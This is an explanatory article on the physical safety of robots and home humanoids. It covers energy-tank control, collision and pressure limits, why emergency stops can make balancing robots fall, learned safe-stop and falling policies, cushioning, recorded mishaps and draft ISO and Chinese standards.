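Some other designs refill the tank with energy that damping removes from the arm. The controller can then use more energy than the tank held at the start, so the designer has to allow for refilling when choosing the starting level.

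### Choosing the size of the tank

Lifting a 1 kg bag by one metre takes about 10 joules, six times what the chest can absorb at the limit for brief contact. If the energy for lifting comes from the tank, a budget small enough to protect a chest would run out before the robot finished. Zanella and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, in which a designer fills the tank with so much energy that it never empties during a task. The robot is still passive by definition, but the tank has no practical effect.

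The power limit partly solves this by limiting how quickly the motors can use a large energy budget. But it doesn't limit the energy the arm has already stored. If the motors supply 5 watts for two seconds, the arm could gain up to 10 joules and deliver them in a few milliseconds. A safe design therefore also needs to limit the arm's kinetic energy.

An energy budget also doesn't control where the energy goes. One joule can push a cup towards a child or away from one. If the robot drops a 1 kg jar from one metre, the jar lands with about 10 joules, none of which leaves the tank during the drop.

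The tank can also fail like any other software, whereas a light arm stays light whatever the software does. If a faulty sensor reports that the hand isn't moving, $p$ in the formula above is zero, so the tank never drains and every command passes at full strength. An intruder could also change the tank's level, just as they could change a motor limit stored in the main computer's memory.

### Learned policies on a budget

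Energy tanks suit learned controllers because the tanks don't depend on how a policy chooses its commands. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares two kinds of policy, one that plans a whole movement in advance and one that chooses a velocity at every step, each with and without a tank. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) also includes the tank's energy budget in training. Its policy, which adjusts the arm's stiffness, learns to avoid emptying the tank or drawing on it too quickly. Zanella and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy learned to complete its task within an energy limit.

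A policy trained to save energy is less likely to use up its energy budget halfway through a task, but it may stop saving energy in an unfamiliar situation. A layer that scales every command still applies there. These experiments show how policies can work within an energy budget, but they didn't measure injury, and a policy that stays within its budget can still exceed a contact limit if the budget is too large.

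### What makers of home humanoids claim

1X's product page, *NEO*, describes its home robot as a 30 kg humanoid with low-inertia tendon drives, a soft polymer body, covered joints that can't pinch, and "low-energy movements necessary for home use". heise's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use* lists weights of 57 kg for Tesla's Optimus Gen2 and up to 70 kg for Figure 02.

These are sensible choices. Suppose NEO's hand has an effective mass of 1 kg. According to the collision model, it could hit a chest at 1.8 metres per second without exceeding ISO's limit for brief contact forces. If gearing added 4 kg to that effective mass, the maximum speed would fall to 0.84 metres per second.

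However, the page also gives a hand speed of 8 metres per second. A 1 kg hand at that speed carries 32 joules and would hit an unpadded chest with about 1,250 newtons, more than four times the limit. To keep the force within the limit, the hand and chest together would have to give by about 22 centimetres, which is more than any thin covering allows. The low inertia that makes an arm safer at low speeds also makes high speeds possible, so NEO depends on software to keep it slow near people.

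1X also lists a HIC below 250 but gives no test speed or method. The 2,350 kg industrial robot scored 246 at 3.7 metres per second, so a score below 250 is weak evidence that a robot is safe to use in a home. HIC also doesn't account for broken facial bones, trapped fingers or blows to the chest. A table of contact forces and pressures for each body part, measured at stated speeds, would be much better evidence.

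The safety record doesn't settle the question yet. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that makers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. But humanoids are only starting to enter workplaces, and some of those already in factories work behind barriers. A robot falling on someone is a separate danger, and low weight matters there too.

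### Knives, coffee and pills

Energy is a poor measure of harm when the robot holds something dangerous. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle causes sharp pain because its pressure exceeds 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, while the ball's stays below 50.

A knife edge one centimetre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide exerts a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre when pressed with a force of only 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of milk. ISO's pressure limit for brief contact at the breastbone is 240 newtons per square centimetre, so this edge may press with at most 2.4 newtons. To stay within that limit, the 4 kg arm could move at only 8 millimetres per second, which effectively bans it from carrying a bare knife near people.

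The danger from hot drinks is heat. A quarter of a litre of coffee at 80 °C releases about 47,000 joules as it cools to skin temperature, but tipping the mug takes a fraction of a joule. A limit on the robot's mechanical energy low enough to prevent a spill would also prevent it from serving coffee. Mechanical energy is irrelevant to medication errors, because handing someone the wrong pill takes no more energy than handing them the right one.

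Such errors could be frequent. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home where robots bring residents coffee and water for their pills. They calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day and acting as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. Soft hands and light arms would make many of these harmless, but not the ones that spill coffee on a resident.

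The 2025 standards partly reflect this. Zanella and colleagues explain that only an application can now qualify as collaborative, not a robot by itself, so an arm that is acceptable with a sponge may be unacceptable with a blade. ISO 10218-2 also excludes loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal and acids. For a household robot, some of the protection can be built into the objects it handles. A lid on the cup, a guard on the blade and a locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time all keep working when the policy makes a mistake.

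## What happens when a robot loses power or control?

A robot can lose power, control or both. It is protected only if it has a safe state that it can reach from whatever it was doing at the time. For example, if the battery fails while a robot is holding a cup with a lid, the lid stays on, but the robot may fall over.

### Seven machines

| Machine | If the power fails | If the controller fails but the power stays on |
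|---|---|---|
| Bolted arm with spring-applied brakes | Brakes close and hold it | May keep moving |
| Wheeled base | Stops, on level ground | May keep driving |
| Four-legged robot | Sinks to the ground | May thrash or walk on |
| Buoyant underwater craft | Floats up | May drive itself down |
| Balancing humanoid | Falls | Probably falls |
| Quadcopter | Falls | Flies off or falls |
| Helicopter | Can descend under control | Crashes |

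For the first four machines, cutting the power is a remedy for a bad controller. For the other three it causes a second emergency.

Electricity holds the arm's brakes open against springs, so the brakes close when the power fails. If they take a twentieth of a second to close, a falling joint drops only about a centimetre before they do. However, a person pinned by the arm stays pinned until someone releases the brakes.

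A wheeled base may need power to stand still on a slope. According to ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button*, a manual page for one such base, the button stops the drive motors but leaves their torque on so that the robot doesn't slide down slopes. If the battery died, the base would need a brake like the arm's to hold its position there.

If its motors fail, a four-legged robot can sink to a lying position, with its body moving mostly straight down between its legs. A 40 kg robot whose body sinks 30 centimetres releases 118 joules. The robot still needs room to stop, and Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises users of its four-legged robot to allow up to about a metre on flat ground and more on slopes.

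An underwater craft that is lighter than water rises when its thrusters stop. The *Trieste*, which reached the deepest part of the ocean in 1960, held its iron ballast in place with electromagnets, so a power failure would have released the ballast and sent the craft up. Surfacing is safe unless there is ice or a ship overhead.

A quadcopter has no safe state in the air, because it falls if its rotors stop. Ignoring drag, a fall from 30 metres takes about 2.5 seconds, and a one-kilogram quadcopter hits the ground at 24 metres per second with 294 joules of kinetic energy. A parachute that slows it to 5 metres per second reduces this to 12.5 joules, but the parachute needs enough height to open and its own trigger and power supply.

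A helicopter can land without its engine. The pilot flattens the blades so that air rushing up through the rotor keeps it turning, which is called autorotation. Near the ground, the pilot steepens the blades again and uses the rotor's stored energy to slow the descent. Autorotation requires working controls and a quick response, within a second or two in some light helicopters. A hovering helicopter may be too low to autorotate. Most quadcopters can't autorotate this way because their blades have a fixed angle.

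### The energy in a standing humanoid

A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor holds

$$mgh = 60 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 530 \text{ joules}$$

A fall releases most of this energy, about 470 joules if the centre of mass ends up 10 centimetres above the floor. That is about 300 times the energy needed to reach ISO's limit for brief contact with a person's chest. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg moving at half a metre per second has only half a joule of kinetic energy.

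If the robot topples like a stiff, uniform rod 1.8 metres tall, its head hits the floor at $\sqrt{3gL}$, or 7.3 metres per second, compared with 5.9 for an object dropped from the same height. A robot that starts at rest, leaning five degrees, takes about 1.3 seconds to fall. Any remedy must work within that time, or sooner if the robot trips while running.

### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

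General machinery standards allow two kinds of emergency stop. The machine either cuts power to its motors at once, or brakes under control and then cuts the power. Both end with the motors off, which suits an arm bolted in place but not a robot that uses its motors to balance.

According to the *Emergency Halt Procedure* in the documentation for Kangaroo, a two-legged research robot, the emergency halt button cuts power to all the motors, so the legs go limp and the robot collapses. Users must secure the robot with a crane or other support before pressing the button. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* notes that such a fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that made someone stop the robot. For example, if someone presses the button because an arm is pushing them, the whole robot may then fall on them.

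The alternative is to leave the power on and have a fallback controller stop the robot. A power cut works even if an intruder has taken over the robot's computer, but a fallback controller running on that computer may not. The fallback controller also needs working sensors and motors.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a fallback controller that leaves the robot standing with both feet on the ground. They call this posture a "minimum risk condition", a term from car safety that can mean pulling over. The comparison is misleading because a standing humanoid, unlike a parked car, needs power to hold its position.

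### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid robot can't stop safely from every position. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the positions from which a Unitree G1 carrying objects from a conveyor could stop safely. They recorded the robot's movements and simulated stops at many moments in the recordings. On five new recordings from the real robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe moments and 70.0% of the safe ones.

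In separate simulations with higher floor friction, the share of unsafe moments it recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. A robot whose feet grip the floor too well can topple when it stops suddenly.

Sun and colleagues also say that a monitor tuned to recognise over 99% of unsafe moments satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, a grade of industrial safety reliability, but their results don't establish this. The setting that reached 99.4% did so in simulation and recognised only 62% of the safe moments. SIL 2 also covers hardware failures and how engineers develop the software, which a test of the monitor's predictions can't assess.

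Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping policy and two networks that estimate whether it will succeed. In simulation, the policy brought a G1 humanoid to a standstill from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 metres per second, but much less often at speeds above 2 to 3 metres per second.

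The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings, about a tenth of a second. Otherwise it lets itself fall with its joints damped. In a test of 16,161 simulated stops, this rule wrongly allowed 31 of the 797 that failed. It also ruled out 1,491 stops, about one in ten of those that would have succeeded, so the robot would have fallen unnecessarily.

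Long and colleagues tried to stop a real G1 during five movements, 30 times each. The attempts failed one to three times for each of the three easiest movements and 28 times for the hardest. For the remaining movement, they report both one failure in 30 and a failure rate of 50%, so one of those figures must be wrong. They didn't record the robot's posture and instead inferred each fall from the same two estimates they were testing, so the experiment is a weak check on those estimates.

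### Slowing or locking the joints

An electric motor can act as a brake without a power supply. When something turns it, it generates a voltage, and if a switch connects the ends of its windings, a current flows that opposes the motion. At a joint turning at speed $\omega$, the torque is

$$\tau = -\frac{N^2K^2}{R}\,\omega$$

where $N$ is the gear ratio, $K$ the motor's torque per ampere and $R$ the electrical resistance. With $N = 20$, $K = 0.1$ and $R = 0.2$ ohms, the joint resists with 20 newton-metres for each radian per second.

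Suppose the 60 kg robot stands with its knees bent and its thighs and shins, each 40 centimetres long, 30 degrees from vertical. Each knee carries a torque of about 59 newton-metres, so it folds at about 3 radians per second and the hips sink at 0.6 metres per second. The collapse is gentle if the robot stays over its feet. But the torque resisting it is pure damping, which vanishes when the joint stops, so it can't hold the robot up. No joint can prevent the body from tipping over the edge of a foot, either.

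This damping works only if the switch closes by itself when the power fails and the windings are intact. It also conflicts with the goal of the previous section, because halving the gear ratio makes a limb lighter to the touch but cuts the damping to a quarter.

Locking the joints with brakes keeps the robot up only if its centre of mass is over its feet and it is moving slowly. If the joints lock mid-stride, the robot topples as a rigid body. Even when it is balanced and moving slowly, it is easy to knock over. If the front edge of the feet is 10 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, tipping the robot over that edge raises its centre of mass by only 5.5 millimetres. A push that supplies about 3.3 joules can therefore start a fall that releases about 500 joules.

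A controlled crouch that lowers the centre of mass by half a metre removes 294 of the 530 joules before the robot falls. The motors, sensors and controller must keep working for about a second, so a crouch helps if the robot detects a fault early but not if it suddenly loses main power and has no reserve supply. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Mint's report compares the collapse to "an imploding building" but gives no test results.

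### Cushioning the fall

Padding can protect a falling robot without power or advance warning. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* tested padding made of a material that stiffens on impact. Bare robot joints failed after about 20 drops from one metre, while padded joints still worked after more than 40. A padded 42 kg humanoid also survived drops from three metres and falls down long staircases.

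Airbags can be thicker than padding because they stay folded until needed. IEEE Spectrum's *Airbags could protect humanoid robots from catastrophic falls* describes tests in Japan, first published in 2016, that put an airbag vest made for riders on a dummy of the 65 kg robot HRP-2Kai. An accelerometer triggered the vest, which inflated in about 0.2 seconds. When the real robot fell with an airbag, its computer froze and part of its neck bent, but it was working again two weeks later. To protect a robot, an airbag needs a full gas cartridge and has to cover the side the robot lands on.

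Learned falling policies use the limbs instead. The policy in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned to form a triangle with the robot's arms, which distributes the impact, and to spread its legs, which lowers the body. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues trained one policy to fall and get up. They switched off the simulated motors for up to a second during training to give the policy practice with short power cuts, but it cannot move the robot until the power returns.

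Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, combined a falling policy with a fall predictor that gave 0.41 seconds' warning in simulation. They report that it cut peak contact force by 68.3% compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. The table compares it with damped joints, which is a fairer test. The damping was also a command to the motors, so it needed power.

| Protection | Test | Without | With |
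|---|---|---|---|
| Knee and hip padding | Dummy of 65 kg robot, peak acceleration | 82–113 g | about 60 g |
| Airbag vest | Same dummy | 82–113 g | 23 g |
| 12 mm of stiffening material | 5 kg weight dropped 1 m, peak force | 86.8 kN | 11.2 kN |
| SafeFall | Simulated G1, peak contact force | 3,138 N | 1,279 N |
| SafeFall | Real G1, peak impulse | 367 N·s | 286 N·s |

The real robot's 22% improvement is close to the 18% reduction in impulse in simulation, which Meng and colleagues measured over a shorter time. They didn't report contact forces for the real falls. The policy is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, but falls on stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

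All these tests measured how well the robot, and in some cases the floor, was protected. Meng and colleagues penalised impacts to the head and hands most heavily in training, because those parts are expensive or hard to do without, but they did not penalise hitting a bystander. A robot that throws out its arms to protect its head might hit someone it would have missed if it had collapsed limply.

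### Recorded falls and mishaps

In November 2025 the Russian humanoid AIdol fell over on stage at its public debut in Moscow. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, but does not report whether anyone tried to stop it or whether a stop control failed.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. The most common type was a fall onto a person, with 18 events. Seven events were control or power faults, and six were mishaps when a robot stopped or restarted. The counts don't include hours of use, so they can't show how likely a fall is.

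### The draft standard for balancing robots

Most robot standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, as IEEE (2025) pointed out in a report on humanoids. The first international standard for robots that balance, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft still under review by national bodies in June 2026. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, defines "actively controlled stability" as a robot's need for active control to stay balanced, when it could become unstable without power. The definition covers two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots.

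Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, said that one of the new hazards the standard has to address is robots falling when they lose power. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. According to DIN, a project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026.

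ISO's public summary describes the scope but gives no limits on falls or stopping. The scope covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control, which would exclude a humanoid that someone always steers remotely. A second part will cover installing such robots in a workplace. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* shows that a revision of the service robot standard ISO 13482, for homes and public places, had reached its final draft by June 2026.

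China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). This limit reduces the force of a walking collision, but not the 530 joules of energy that a 60 kg robot has from its height. At that speed, the robot's motion adds only 7.5 joules.

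### Fences, wheels or backup controllers

Companies disagree about what to do until balancing robots are safer. One option is to keep people away. Mint reports that Agility's humanoids work inside a plexiglass cage at a car-parts factory. A cage protects people from every kind of fall if it is strong enough or leaves room for the robot's full height and reach. But caging humanoids gives up the main argument for using them, which is that they can work in places built for people.

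Dexmate, a company in California, puts long arms on a wheeled base with the battery low down. A kerb or a heavy load at arm's length can still tip a wheeled robot, so its co-founder's claim to Mint that the robot "will not fall" is too strong, but it is much harder to tip than a humanoid. If a 60 kg robot has its centre of mass 40 centimetres up and 30 centimetres from the edge of its base, tipping it takes 59 joules, about 18 times as much as tipping the locked humanoid. The wheeled robot also stays up when the power fails, but it can't climb stairs.

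Others rely on better control. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions aren't safe. Duplicate computers, sensors and power supplies would make falls rarer, just as the backup channels made loss of control less likely in the X-29. But a spare computer can't replace a broken knee or keep a foot from slipping, and two copies of the same policy make the same mistake. Redundancy also doesn't reduce the energy of a fall. Wheels are therefore a strong option where the floor is flat. Where a job needs legs, the evidence for now better supports putting a fence around the robot, because the published tests of stopping and falling policies don't show that a balancing robot can fail safely beside a person.
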